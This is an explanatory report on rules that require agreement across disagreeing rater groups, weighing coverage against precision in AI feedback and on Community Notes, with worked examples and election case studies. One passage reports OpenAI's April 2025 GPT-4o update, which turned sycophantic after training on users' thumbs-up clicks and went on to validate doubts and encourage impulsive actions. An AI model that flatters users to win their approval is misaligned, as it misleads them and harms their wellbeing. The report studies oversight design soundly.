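# Coverage versus precision when AI oversight requires agreement across disagreeing rater groups

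## What it means to require agreement across disagreeing raters

A cross-group agreement rule approves or rejects an item only when raters from groups that usually disagree support the same verdict. If one group approves and the other rejects, the item has no verdict. Researchers also call this approach bridging, and *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) describes bridging-based ranking as a measure of whether a statement has high approval in every cluster of users. The largest working example is Community Notes, the system on the social network X in which volunteers write and rate notes on other people's posts.

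Requiring agreement across groups matters for AI oversight because developers rely on human ratings at several points, and the raters often disagree about politics. The rule prevents either side from settling a result alone, but it leaves many items undecided.

### How ratings steer AI systems

People rate a language model's output during training, before release and after release. In training, according to *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), paid annotators typically compare answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to score any answer, and the developer then adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

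OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the later stages. Before a launch, in-house experts try the new ChatGPT model by hand. OpenAI also gives it to a small number of users in an A/B test and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. After the launch, OpenAI uses the same clicks to flag problems, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. In a separate project, CoVal, OpenAI scored model answers against criteria written by members of the public to measure the gap between how models behave and what different people want from them.

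At each of these points, someone has to merge many ratings into one result, and the ratings rarely match. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), Ali, Zhao and colleagues had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and helpfulness. About three people rated each answer on a five-point scale, and their scores differed in 85.3% of cases.

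### Why raters split along political lines

Much of this disagreement is personal. In the study by Ali and colleagues, liberals and conservatives differed a good deal among themselves. But some of the disagreement follows politics. Conservatives rated the same answers 27.9% more sensitive and 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, though politics had no significant effect on ratings of toxicity, helpfulness or stereotyping.

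The gap is easier to see on contested policy. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 7,434 people in the United States to rate AI answers on 20 issues such as abortion and gun control, and converted their approval to a scale from 0 to 1. Answers that argued for one side scored about 0.75 with that side and below 0.5 with the other. Default answers, written without instructions to take a side, also divided people. GPT's averaged 0.72 among liberals and 0.60 among conservatives.

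A camp's approval is weak evidence that an answer is correct, partly because these issues depend on values, so no fact can settle them. Raters also do not seem to separate approval from other judgments. Participants rated each answer for fairness and bias as well as approval, and the ratings were so closely correlated that Stray and colleagues treat them as one underlying attitude, an approval with ideological motives. One participant disliked an answer on school vouchers that gave a paragraph to each side, because "There are not two sides of this coin". Any measure of correctness therefore needs a standard from outside the raters.

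A camp here is a set of raters who tend to rate alike and to differ from another set. Raters may declare their camp, such as by naming a party, or a system may infer it from their past ratings. The two methods can give different results because political disagreement does not always follow party lines. In the data of Stray and colleagues, positions on labor unions and the death penalty had little to do with the main liberal-conservative divide. Members of opposing parties can also make similar judgments. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes an experiment in which more than 10,000 people judged the slant of 24 models on 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning, although Republicans perceived a stronger slant.

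### Why a majority vote favors the larger camp

The simplest way to combine ratings is a majority vote, and its result depends on who the raters are. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), a work on using crowds against misinformation, reports a group of 200 US crowd workers in which 46% were Democrats, 28% Republicans and 23% independents. Democrats were therefore about 62% of those who named one of the two parties. If the two parties always voted as opposing blocs, Democrats would decide the result on more than three-quarters of nine-person panels drawn at random from these partisans, and on almost all panels of 101. Adding raters reduces random error, but it makes the larger party more likely to decide the result.

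Capture occurs when one camp's preferences decide the verdicts. A lopsided rater pool and a rule that counts votes are enough to cause it, even without conspiracy or bad faith. Captured verdicts can still be right, since the controlling camp may judge some kinds of items very well.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, note that many prominent deployments reduce each comparison to the majority's choice before training the reward model. Without that step, and with unlimited data, the standard method instead ranks answers by their Borda score, which is the probability that a random rater prefers the answer to a randomly drawn alternative. Suppose 60% of raters rank answer X above Y and Y above Z, while the other 40% rank Y above Z and Z above X. X beats each rival by 60 to 40, so its Borda score is 0.6. Y gets only 40% against X, but every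 rater prefers it to Z, so its score is (0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.7. The compromise answer Y therefore ranks first by Borda score, although X would win a majority vote against either rival.

In the same case, this protection fails once the larger camp exceeds two-thirds of the raters, because X then comes out ahead. It also fails when there are only two answers to compare, because the Borda score and the majority vote then always pick the same one. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues more broadly that averaging, like majority voting, suppresses minority viewpoints.

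### Coverage, precision and the choice of pool

A rule that sometimes gives no verdict takes two measures to evaluate. Coverage is the share of items in a stated pool that receive a verdict. Precision is the share of verdicts that are right when checked against a standard independent of the raters. If a pool holds N items, of which V receive a verdict and R receive the right one, coverage is V/N and precision is R/V.

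Coverage and precision also appear in research on models that may decline to answer, where the usual term is risk, or one minus precision. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Of all questions, the first model answers 4.95% correctly and 0.05% incorrectly, while the second answers 72% correctly and 8% incorrectly. These figures don't show which model is better at choosing what to leave unanswered. A fair comparison of that ability requires equal coverage, because the second model might also reach 99% precision if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

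Low coverage also makes training less effective. Ali and colleagues fine-tuned models on the same toxicity ratings, merged in different ways. Toxicity fell by 0.242 when they kept every rating, by 0.158 with a majority vote, and by only 0.039 when they kept just the answers on which all raters agreed. The last reduction may be smaller partly because the filter left less data to train on. The filter also required agreement among individuals, which is stricter than agreement between camps.

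Coverage means little until the pool is named, and there are at least four candidates:

- Proposed reviews. On Community Notes the raters judge notes, and one post can attract several. If five notes compete on a post and one receives a verdict, coverage of proposed notes is 20%, although the post itself has a note with a verdict. The publication rate, the share of proposed notes that raters approve and the public sees, is narrower still, because rejections are verdicts too.
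- Items that someone reviewed. This pool leaves out everything that no rater opened, so it tends to give a flattering figure.
- Items that someone asked to have reviewed. Here the requests that nobody took up count against coverage.
- All outputs, whether or not anyone noticed a problem with them.

For AI systems, the gap between the second pool and the last is very large. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) examined nine weeks of use of a coding assistant inside Google. The 372 developers produced about 36,000 turns of conversation and clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of them, or 0.6%. Even a rule that decided every rated turn would leave more than 99% of the outputs undecided. A cross-group agreement rule also needs at least one rater from each group to look at the same answer, but those clicks came from single users, and most chatbot answers have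 only one reader.

Requiring agreement between two camps of human raters is harder at high volume, because the raters can judge only a small sample of the messages. By mid-2025, people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day and over 700 million people used it weekly, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) suggests that the daily count is now higher.

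### An invented example with 1,000 answers

In this invented example, two camps have both rated all 1,000 AI answers in a pool, and camp A has most of the raters. 600 of the answers are neutral and 400 flatter camp A. Half of each kind are sound, meaning they would pass an outside check.

Each camp approves 90% of sound neutral answers and 10% of unsound ones. Camp A approves 90% of flattering answers, whether or not they are sound. Camp B is suspicious of flattering answers and approves 30% of the sound ones and 5% of the unsound ones. The camps err independently, so the chance that both approve an answer is the product of their separate chances.

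| Answers | Camp A is right | Both approve | Both reject | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 neutral, sound | 270 | 0.9 × 0.9 × 300 = 243 | 0.1 × 0.1 × 300 = 3 | 54 |
| 300 neutral, unsound | 270 | 0.1 × 0.1 × 300 = 3 | 0.9 × 0.9 × 300 = 243 | 54 |
| 200 flattering, sound | 180 | 0.9 × 0.3 × 200 = 54 | 0.1 × 0.7 × 200 = 14 | 132 |
| 200 flattering, unsound | 20 | 0.9 × 0.05 × 200 = 9 | 0.1 × 0.95 × 200 = 19 | 172 |
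| All 1,000 | 740 | 309 | 279 | 412 |

A pooled vote follows camp A. It decides all 1,000 answers and gets 740 right, a precision of 74%. This is a clear case of capture, because camp B could reverse all its ratings without changing any verdict.

If a verdict requires both camps to approve or both to reject, 309 + 279 = 588 answers receive one. The verdict is right when both camps approve a sound answer or both reject an unsound one, which happens for 243 + 54 + 243 + 19 = 559 answers, or 95% of the 588. Issuing fewer verdicts would not by itself have raised accuracy this much. If 412 of the pooled verdicts had been removed at random, about 435 of the remaining 588 would have been right, still 74%.

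The improvement is uneven. On neutral answers, coverage is 82% (492 of 600) and precision is 99%. On flattering answers, coverage drops to 24% (96 of 400) and precision to 76% (73 of 96). Camp A approves sound and unsound flattery at the same rate, so only camp B's vote helps distinguish them. Verdicts on flattering answers are right 86% of the time (54 of 63) when both camps approve, but only 58% of the time (19 of 33) when both reject, because camp B rejects most of these answers whatever their quality.

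Whether the agreement rule is worth using depends on how much harm a wrong verdict does compared with a missing one. The rule makes 29 errors, compared with 260 for the pooled vote, and approves 9 unsound flattering answers instead of 180. But it also produces 181 fewer correct verdicts. The rule gives each camp a veto, so camp B could block every approval by rejecting everything, even though it cannot get anything approved on its own.

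### When both camps make the same mistake

The 95% depends on the assumption that the camps err independently. On neutral answers each camp is wrong 10% of the time, so if their errors are independent, both are wrong 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of the time. But people in opposing camps still share a language, a culture, many misconceptions and a tendency to trust fluent writing. Nam and colleagues point out that a user can be satisfied with an answer that is plausible but subtly incorrect. People in either camp can make that mistake.

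Suppose instead that the two camps' errors on neutral answers have a correlation of 0.5. The chance that both are wrong becomes 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.055. The camps now agree on 546 of the 600 neutral answers and are wrong on 33 of them, up from 6. Precision falls from 99% to 94%, while coverage rises from 82% to 91%. If the errors coincide completely, the camps agree on all 600 and are wrong on 60, as many as camp A alone. Higher coverage can therefore result from shared error, which cannot be detected from the ratings alone.

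An April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI released it on the strength of the positive signals, although some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. The model was markedly sycophantic. It validated doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after the release and acknowledged that user feedback can favor more agreeable answers. Liberals and conservatives probably both like flattery, so requiring agreement between the two groups might well have let the update through.

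Even with independent errors, the 412 undecided answers in the example remain a problem, and 304 of them flatter camp A. Letting camp A decide them restores the pooled vote, and camp A is right on only 181, or 44%, which is worse than chance. Camp B would be right on 231, but only because the invented pool contains nothing that flatters camp B, and letting it decide would give control to the smaller camp. Can coverage rise on the items where the camps disagree without restoring camp A's control?

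## Community Notes: how the rule works and how often it reaches a verdict

Community Notes provides real figures on this question, because X has applied a cross-group agreement rule to millions of notes and publishes the ratings and the scoring code. Volunteers, whom X calls contributors, write notes on posts, nearly always with a link to a source, and rate each other's notes helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. An algorithm then approves each note, rejects it, or leaves it without a verdict, with the status "Needs More Ratings". X shows approved notes to everyone, directly under the post.

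### From a supermajority vote to agreement across viewpoints

The program began in January 2021 as Birdwatch, a pilot on what was then Twitter, with 500 people on the first day. Baxter, Coleman and colleagues recall in *The Making of Community Notes* that a note at first needed 84% helpful ratings to count as valid. Any pooled vote favors the larger camp, even with a threshold that high. The team also planned to publish its data and code, so anyone who wanted to push a note through could see how many more votes it needed. The team tried several alternatives, including variants of PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages by their links, and chose a bridging algorithm because it did best in their tests.

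On February 28, 2022, Twitter began requiring a note to win agreement from people who had sometimes disagreed in their past ratings, and told contributors about the change in a banner. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared the eight months before the change with the seven months after it, using 8,805 English-language notes. A smaller share of notes reached a verdict under the new rule than under the old one, although the share grew over the following months.

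Contributors also became less divided. Their estimated viewpoints formed two distinct peaks before the change and less pronounced ones afterwards, even among people who rated notes in both periods. The researchers also used contributors' ratings of each other's notes to measure how cleanly they split into two opposing blocs. On this measure, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect split, the score fell from 0.74 to 0.65. Hostile relationships rose from 32% to 39% of the total, but fewer of them followed a single dividing line. The study has no control group, and the number of people rating notes doubled between the two periods, so the new rule may not be the only cause.

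The evidence on quality is weaker. Bertani and colleagues had ten outside evaluators rate each of 160 notes, 80 from each period. On a scale from −100 to 100, the average helpfulness score was 15.5 before the change and 28.8 after it, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.155). They drew the notes at random, whatever their status, so the comparison measures the quality of what contributors wrote, not whether the new algorithm approved better notes than the old vote would have.

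### How the algorithm scores a note

The algorithm first turns each rating into a number: 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. It then looks for the values that best predict all the ratings with this formula:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

- μ is a baseline for all ratings.
- i_u is the rater intercept, which is higher for lenient raters.
- i_n is the note intercept, the estimate of how helpful the note is once viewpoints are accounted for.
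- f_u and f_n are the viewpoint factors of the rater and the note. Their product is positive if both are on the same side of zero and negative if they are on opposite sides.

Community Notes gives similar factors to people who rate notes alike and distant factors to people who rate them differently, without any input about their politics. In the United States, the result is close to a left-right scale. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) found that 95.0% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress had a factor on one side of zero, and 94.6% of those on posts by Democratic members had a factor on the other.

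The formula alone would not stop a popular but one-sided note. If only one camp rates a note and likes it, a high note intercept or a high note factor would predict those ratings equally well. Regularization, a penalty on large values, determines which one the algorithm chooses. The algorithm minimizes the squared prediction errors plus 0.15 times the square of each intercept and 0.03 times the square of each factor. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), who introduced the algorithm in *Birdwatch*, made the penalty on intercepts five times as heavy as the penalty on factors so that viewpoint would explain as much as possible.

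Suppose every rater of a note has a factor of 1 and rates it 0.6 above the baseline. The note's intercept and factor must then add up to about 0.6. Putting all of this in the intercept gives a penalty of 0.15 × 0.6² = 0.054, while putting it all in the factor gives 0.03 × 0.6² = 0.011. The penalty is lowest, at 0.009, when the intercept is 0.1 and the factor is 0.5. The note therefore gets an intercept of about 0.1 whether ten or a thousand such raters approve of it, and the intercept can rise further only if raters from the other side approve too.

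The verdict depends mainly on the note intercept. The algorithm approves notes at 0.40 or above. In 2022 it rejected notes at −0.08 or below, while *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) puts the rejection threshold at −0.05. Notes in between get no verdict. The approval threshold is deliberately much further from zero than the rejection threshold, because Wojcik and colleagues preferred missing good notes to showing bad ones, which could harm Twitter's reputation. The current system also requires the note factor to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, according to *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026).

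The algorithm runs twice. Before the second run, it drops contributors whose early ratings matched the provisional verdicts less than 66% of the time and those whose own notes scored badly. In 2022 this removed about half of all raters and ratings. The filter keeps out careless and malicious raters, but it also gives other raters a reason to guess the consensus.

### Two notes with the same approval

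In this invented example, 20 contributors rate two notes. Seventeen are from camp A and have a factor of 1, and three are from camp B and have a factor of −1. The baseline μ is 0.3, and no contributor is unusually lenient or strict. Each note gets 17 helpful ratings out of 20.

| | First note | Second note |
|---|---|---|
| Approval in camp A | 17 of 17 | 14 of 17 |
| Approval in camp B | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
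| Raw approval | 85% | 85% |
| Note factor | 0.50 | −0.08 |
| Note intercept | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Result under the 84% vote | Approved | Approved |
| Result under the agreement rule | No verdict | Approved |

When the two camps are equally far from zero, the note intercept is close to the average of their approval rates, minus the baseline. For the first note, that is (100% + 0%)/2 − 0.3 = 0.2. For the second, it is (82% + 100%)/2 − 0.3 = 0.61, which the penalty reduces to 0.60. The size of each camp has little effect on the intercept. If another 17 members of camp A approve the first note, its raw approval rises to 92% but its intercept stays at 0.20.

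Averaging the camps is still weaker than requiring a majority in each. Suppose 20 people from each camp rate a third note, and all of camp A approve it but only nine of camp B do. Its intercept is 0.42 and its factor is 0.27, so it passes both limits even though 11 of camp B's 20 raters opposed it. X has since added a check for such cases, with a default minimum of four net helpful ratings from the minority side (set in *sourcecode/scoring/mf_group_scorer.py*). Camp B's net figure is 9 − 11 = −2, so a check of this kind would stop the note.

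### The scorers that X uses now

X now uses several models. Andreou and Sirivianos list an "Expansion" model, models for particular topics, models for particular groups of contributors and a newer method called Gaussian aggregation. Each still places raters and notes on one line of disagreement. The topic models use the same limit on the note factor, with a default of 0.5 in *sourcecode/scoring/mf_topic_scorer.py*. According to *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025), a change to X's documentation, a note also faces a higher bar for approval when a surprising number of raters who would not normally call such a note "Incorrect" do so.

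The Gaussian method is an attempt to raise coverage. *The Trust-Consensus Paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025) dates its pilot to November 2025 and describes it as a response to criticism that notes appear too slowly. X said the method could produce many more helpful notes, and at first showed the extra notes only to a random test group. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) reports that by June 2026 the original model, the Expansion model and two main variants of each still accounted for 89.4% of publication decisions.

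Outsiders can check most of this. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the basic model on public data and found that a randomly chosen note that X had approved had a higher intercept than a randomly chosen note it had rejected 99.3% of the time.

### How accurate the approved notes are

Baxter and colleagues argue that agreement is most informative on divisive subjects, because people who have often disagreed tend to agree on a note only when it is very accurate. In terms of the earlier example with 1,000 answers, their argument assumes that the camps' errors are close to independent. Several studies bear on this, but they measure different things.

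Wojcik and colleagues ran survey experiments in which Twitter users who were not contributors saw a potentially misleading post either alone or with a note. In December 2021, with 7,387 respondents and 38 notes, people who saw notes that the new algorithm favored were 41% less likely to agree with the post's claim. For notes that passed the old 84% vote, the reduction was 22%. In a second wave in April 2022, with 15,935 respondents and 46 notes, the reduction for the new algorithm was 26%. This wave included notes that scored too low for publication, which may partly explain the smaller effect. Republicans and Democrats both rated the new algorithm's notes as more helpful than those of the simpler methods, by about 10 and three percentage points respectively.

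These results show that the notes persuade people in both parties. The results don't measure precision, because a convincing note with a mistake could also make readers doubt a post.

The clearest measurement of precision comes from a 2024 JAMA study by Allen, Desai and colleagues. According to a summary by Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues, medical professionals rated 205 notes about COVID-19 and found 97% of them accurate. For a sample of that size, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 94% to 99%. The professionals' judgments were independent of the Community Notes raters, and vaccines were a politically divisive subject. But there is also a large body of medical evidence on vaccines, so contributors who looked for a good source could find one.

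Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues also cite two comparisons with professional fact-checkers. In one, Birdwatch agreed with published fact-checks significantly more often than it disagreed. In the other, volunteer and professional fact-checkers in Taiwan largely reached the same conclusions. The contributors' conclusions are not fully independent of the professionals', since contributors often rely on professional work. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found links to fact-checking organizations in 3.5% of proposed notes, although a contributor can also use a fact-check without linking to it.

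A newer comparison, *Fact-check?* (2026), uses Grok, X's AI chatbot, as the standard. It covers 19,042 posts that users had asked Grok to verify. X displayed a critical note on about 7% of the posts that Grok judged false and on about 1.6% of those it judged true. Some of the notes on posts it judged true were probably reasonable, because 37.4% of them added context or corrected a detail without disputing the main claim. In the remaining cases, Grok and the raters disagreed, and either could be wrong.

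These checks leave large gaps. For the 2022 surveys, Wojcik and colleagues removed posts that broke Twitter's rules, could cause harm (such as those using images of children to argue against COVID vaccines), or made sense only as part of a thread. The remaining posts came from a pilot limited to US contributors. The comparisons with professionals cover only claims that a fact-checker chose to examine. None of this work gives a separate accuracy rate for notes on elections, wars or immigration. X's own engineers still cite the COVID-19 study when they describe the notes as accurate in 2026. The studies also don't report how many rejected notes deserved rejection.

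### How many notes get a verdict

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti give the fullest count of proposed notes. By March 2025, contributors had written 1.88 million notes, of which 73% called a post misleading. The algorithm had approved 11.97% of those and rejected 2.81%, so coverage was 14.78%. The other 85.22% had no verdict.

Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues report that the share of approved notes has mostly declined since May 2024. The later figures below are not directly comparable with the first because they cover different sets of notes. The last row comes from *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), by Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the program at X's parent company.

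| Pool of notes | Approved | Rejected | No verdict | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes calling a post misleading, to March 2025 | 11.97% | 2.81% | 85.22% | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
| Notes from January 2024 to June 2026 | 9.4% | 3.5% | 87.1% | Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues |
| Human-written notes with at least ten ratings or a verdict, June 2026 | 10.4% | 9.0% | 80.6% | Miller and colleagues |

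Part of the problem is a shortage of ratings. Miller and colleagues report that a note effectively needs ten ratings for approval, and that 54% of undecided notes have fewer. But more ratings alone would not solve the problem. Even after leaving out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, about four in five human-written notes had no verdict (last row of the table).

The shortage of ratings is getting worse. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) reports that proposed notes rose by 59% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while ratings per note fell by 35%. This implies that the total number of ratings barely changed (1.59 × 0.65 = 1.03). AI systems, which X has allowed to propose notes since September 2025, probably account for much of the growth in proposals. According to Miller and colleagues, they have also helped to raise the number of notes approved each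 day by 86%, so the public sees more notes even though most proposals still fail.

Raters also avoid notes that take effort to evaluate. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) found that contributors proposed notes on hard-to-check and easy-to-check claims at the same rate, but notes on hard-to-check claims received fewer ratings and were less likely to win approval. The number of unhelpful ratings didn't fall significantly, so the researchers concluded that people were skipping these notes rather than opposing them. Some notes therefore lack a verdict for reasons other than disagreement between camps.

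The people who built the system don't see every undecided note as a failure. Baxter and colleagues point out that many proposed notes are inaccurate or badly written, and argue that a correct note that readers find unfair may persuade nobody and could damage trust in all the other notes. The first argument is a sound reason not to publish every note. It is a weaker defense of low coverage, because bad notes ought to be rejected, and most notes are neither approved nor rejected. De la Fuente and colleagues found that accurate, well-sourced notes about politically charged events often went unpublished, though they agree that showing more notes on such subjects could erode the trust that makes notes effective. If that is right, the system has to give up some coverage to stay credible.

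### How many misleading posts get a note

Whether a misleading post has any approved note matters more to readers than the status of a particular note. Users can request a note, and by March 2025 they had made 4.83 million requests about 1.91 million posts. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 17.1% of posts with at least five requests eventually got an approved note. But 79.3% of requested posts had a request from only one user, and contributors proposed a note for 12.5% of those.

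*Fact-check?* covers a similar pool, the posts that people asked Grok to check, and shows at which stage posts fail to get a displayed note. Of the posts that Grok judged false, 25.4% received a note calling them misleading. X displayed such a note on 27.5% of those, which gives the 7% mentioned above. A more permissive agreement rule would have made no difference for nearly three-quarters of the posts that Grok judged false, because they had no critical note for raters to judge.

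False posts with at least one proposed note got an approved note at more than twice the usual approval rate for a single note. One reason is that a post can have several proposed notes. Posts that people ask about may also attract more attention, and the critical notes on these false posts had a median of 45 ratings, compared with the minimum of ten.

Nobody knows how many misleading posts X carries, so there is no reliable figure for the share that receive a note. Researchers can instead start from a list of known falsehoods, as de la Fuente and colleagues did for Hurricanes Helene and Milton, which struck the United States in 2024. In their sample of false claims with high engagement, 10% received a visible note, after an average of 46 hours. Coverage may be higher in a normal week, because facts change quickly and rumors multiply during a crisis. Coverage also varies by subject, and is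 lower for election-related notes than for others from the same period.

### How long a verdict takes

A note that appears after everyone has read the post has little effect, even if it is accurate. For notes approved between January and March 2025, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a median delay of 15 hours and 17 minutes from the post's publication and 4 hours and 47 minutes from the note's submission. Medians can't be subtracted exactly, but the difference suggests that most of the delay comes before the approved note is submitted, and a smaller part comes from the search for agreement.

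A typical note appears after 15 hours, but some take far longer, which pulls up the average. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a study of the program's first four years, reports an average of 26 hours. Bertani and colleagues compare this with the half-life of reposts on X, which is about six hours. If reposting keeps declining at that rate, around 83% of a post's reposts have already happened by hour 15.

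Rating does not seem to have become faster. The think tank R Street (2026) found that between September 2025 and March 2026, the median time to a verdict was 6.0 hours for AI-written notes and 6.3 hours for human-written ones. These figures may not be strictly comparable with the earlier median, which covers only approvals, but they suggest that AI writers can shorten the wait for a note much more easily than the wait for raters.

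### Meta's version

Meta ended its third-party fact-checking program in the United States and introduced its own Community Notes in 2025. It uses a similar agreement rule, publishing a note only if people who have disagreed in past ratings agree that it is helpful, according to its *Community Notes* page. Contributors must be over 18 and have an account at least six months old and in good standing, according to Meta's *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025), in which the company asked its Oversight Board for advice on taking the program abroad.

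In September 2025 a Meta executive said the program had more than 70,000 contributors and 15,000 notes, of which Meta had published 6%, or about 900. That is about half the publication rate that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found on X. A low rate is not surprising at that stage, because the program was only months old and a new system has little rating history from which to learn who usually disagrees with whom. X's data let outsiders tell whether a note went unpublished because it had too few ratings or because its raters were divided. Outsiders cannot do this for the 94% of notes that Meta left unpublished because, as de la Fuente and colleagues point out, Meta has published neither its algorithm nor its ratings.

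## Elections, distrust of institutions and small languages: which claims get no verdict

After the Los Angeles mayoral primary on June 2, 2026, posts on X falsely claimed that Spencer Pratt, a prominent conservative challenger, had received none of the 24,000 votes in a late update to the count. The Associated Press's automated feed had added about 24,000 votes for one group of candidates and, sixty seconds later, the votes for the group that included Pratt. Someone took a screenshot between the two updates. Over both updates, Pratt gained 21,870 votes and the incumbent, Karen Bass, gained 12,850.

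*Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (DiResta, 2026) reports 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim, based on Community Notes data downloaded on June 10. The posts had about 25 million views in total. X published none of the notes, although 51 of them correctly disputed the claim, citing sources such as the county's official results page. The Trump administration's own US attorney in Los Angeles had also reviewed the county's records and called the claim false.

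The rule also held back mistaken notes. Eight of the 60 notes argued that the rumor was true, and X's AI drafting tool at first produced a note that confirmed the screenshot without checking the claim behind it. X therefore approved no false notes about the rumor, but readers got no correction.

### Why more ratings would not have helped

The notes about Pratt had plenty of ratings. NoteTracker, a dashboard run by Toronto Metropolitan University, classified nearly all of them as "No Consensus", meaning that raters disagreed, rather than as having too few ratings.

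In the earlier two-camp example, a note's intercept was roughly the average of the camps' approval rates minus 0.3, and a note needed an intercept of at least 0.40 to be approved. Suppose everyone in one camp approves a correction but only 10% of the other camp does. The intercept is then (100% + 10%)/2 − 0.3 = 0.25, whether 20 people or 20,000 rate the note. To reach 0.40, the correction would need approval from at least 40% of the second camp.

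DiResta's explanation for the Los Angeles case is that a party with a strong motive to believe a rumor can veto a basic fact-check. Under the agreement rule, a camp can block a note because the note is bad or because the fact is unwelcome. A different mix of raters could also have changed the result. DiResta points out that raters are often people who saw the post, so a post that circulates in one camp may not attract a diverse set of them. She doubts that this explains the Los Angeles case, because millions of people saw the posts and many tried to rebut them.

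### Election notes in four countries

The same pattern appears in larger samples. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used keywords to find notes about four national elections. They compared the publication rate of these notes with the rate for all notes from the same period, from one month before each vote to one week after.

| Election | Election notes published | All notes published |
|---|---|---|
| United States, presidential, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
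| United Kingdom, general, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, legislative, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, federal, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

The US rate for election notes was less than half the overall rate. In the other three countries, the election rate was about a quarter lower than the overall rate. The overall rates in the last column include election notes, so the gap between elections and other subjects is wider than the table shows. By comparison, X published 39% of notes that reported scams, fraud or impersonation, which hardly anyone has a political reason to defend.

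Andreou and Sirivianos found a similar ranking in data up to June 2026, although they used different keywords. X published 10.85% of all notes in their data. The rate was 27.2% for notes about scams, 9.0% for COVID-19 and vaccines, 7.4% for elections, 6.7% for immigration and 6.3% for Israel and Gaza.

A shortage of ratings is unlikely to explain the low publication rates for political notes. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's data, political content made up 65.2% of the posts but drew 76.6% of the ratings. A better alternative explanation is that election notes are worse on average, since contributors may write them to score political points. De la Fuente and colleagues reviewed the 25 most-rated notes about the 2024 US elections. They judged 11 to be accurate, necessary and in line with X's standards, but X had published only two of those. The other 14 fell short in some way, so there is some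 support for both poor notes and disagreement between rater groups as explanations.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that tracks online speech, found a similar result. According to Fortune (2024), it examined 283 misleading posts about the US elections and found that X displayed no accurate correction on 209 of them, or 74%. Both organizations relied on their own analysts to decide what was accurate, so a reader who distrusts such organizations may not accept their count. Easier subjects received more notes. In a sample described by Poynter (2024), the posts with the most notes were about celebrity endorsements, and 41 notes went to spam about a change to X's like button.

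Prominent political accounts also receive few approved notes. Among posts with proposed notes, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found an approved note on about 3% of Elon Musk's and fewer than 0.1% of those from Kamala Harris's campaign. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because these figures cover only posts that were still online, and users often delete a post after a note appears on it. By the time the researchers collected the data, 33.4% of posts with an approved note had disappeared, compared with 15.1% of posts with only undecided or rejected notes.

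Approved notes appeared on posts from the left and the right in all 13 countries studied, so the low rates don't mean that one party controls the verdicts. Among US posts with proposed notes, approved notes appeared on 12.9% of those by right-leaning users and 8.3% of those by left-leaning users. Different deletion habits could explain part of that gap.

### The 2026 US midterms

Before the midterm elections of November 3, 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates the credibility of news sites, collected posts on X that spread false claims about the vote. According to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026), 13 of the posts carried a Community Note and 93.1% did not, which implies a sample of about 188. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) adds that posts spreading 23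 of the 27 falsehoods in the study went unflagged. Musk's account promoted at least four of the falsehoods, and none of those posts had a note.

The 93.1% figure is less exceptional than it sounds, because X also displayed no critical note on about 93% of all the posts that Grok judged false in the comparison described earlier. NewsGuard's figure combines posts whose notes failed to win agreement with posts for which nobody proposed a note, so it doesn't show how many posts lacked a note because of the agreement rule.

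The midterms were also the first nationwide US vote since Meta replaced its professional fact-checkers with Community Notes. *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026) covers 6,519 notes that Meta published on Facebook, Instagram and Threads between October 4 and November 3. An AI model classified 1,669 of them, about a quarter, as political. Mantzarlis checked 5% of the classifications by hand and agreed with 90% of the ones he checked.

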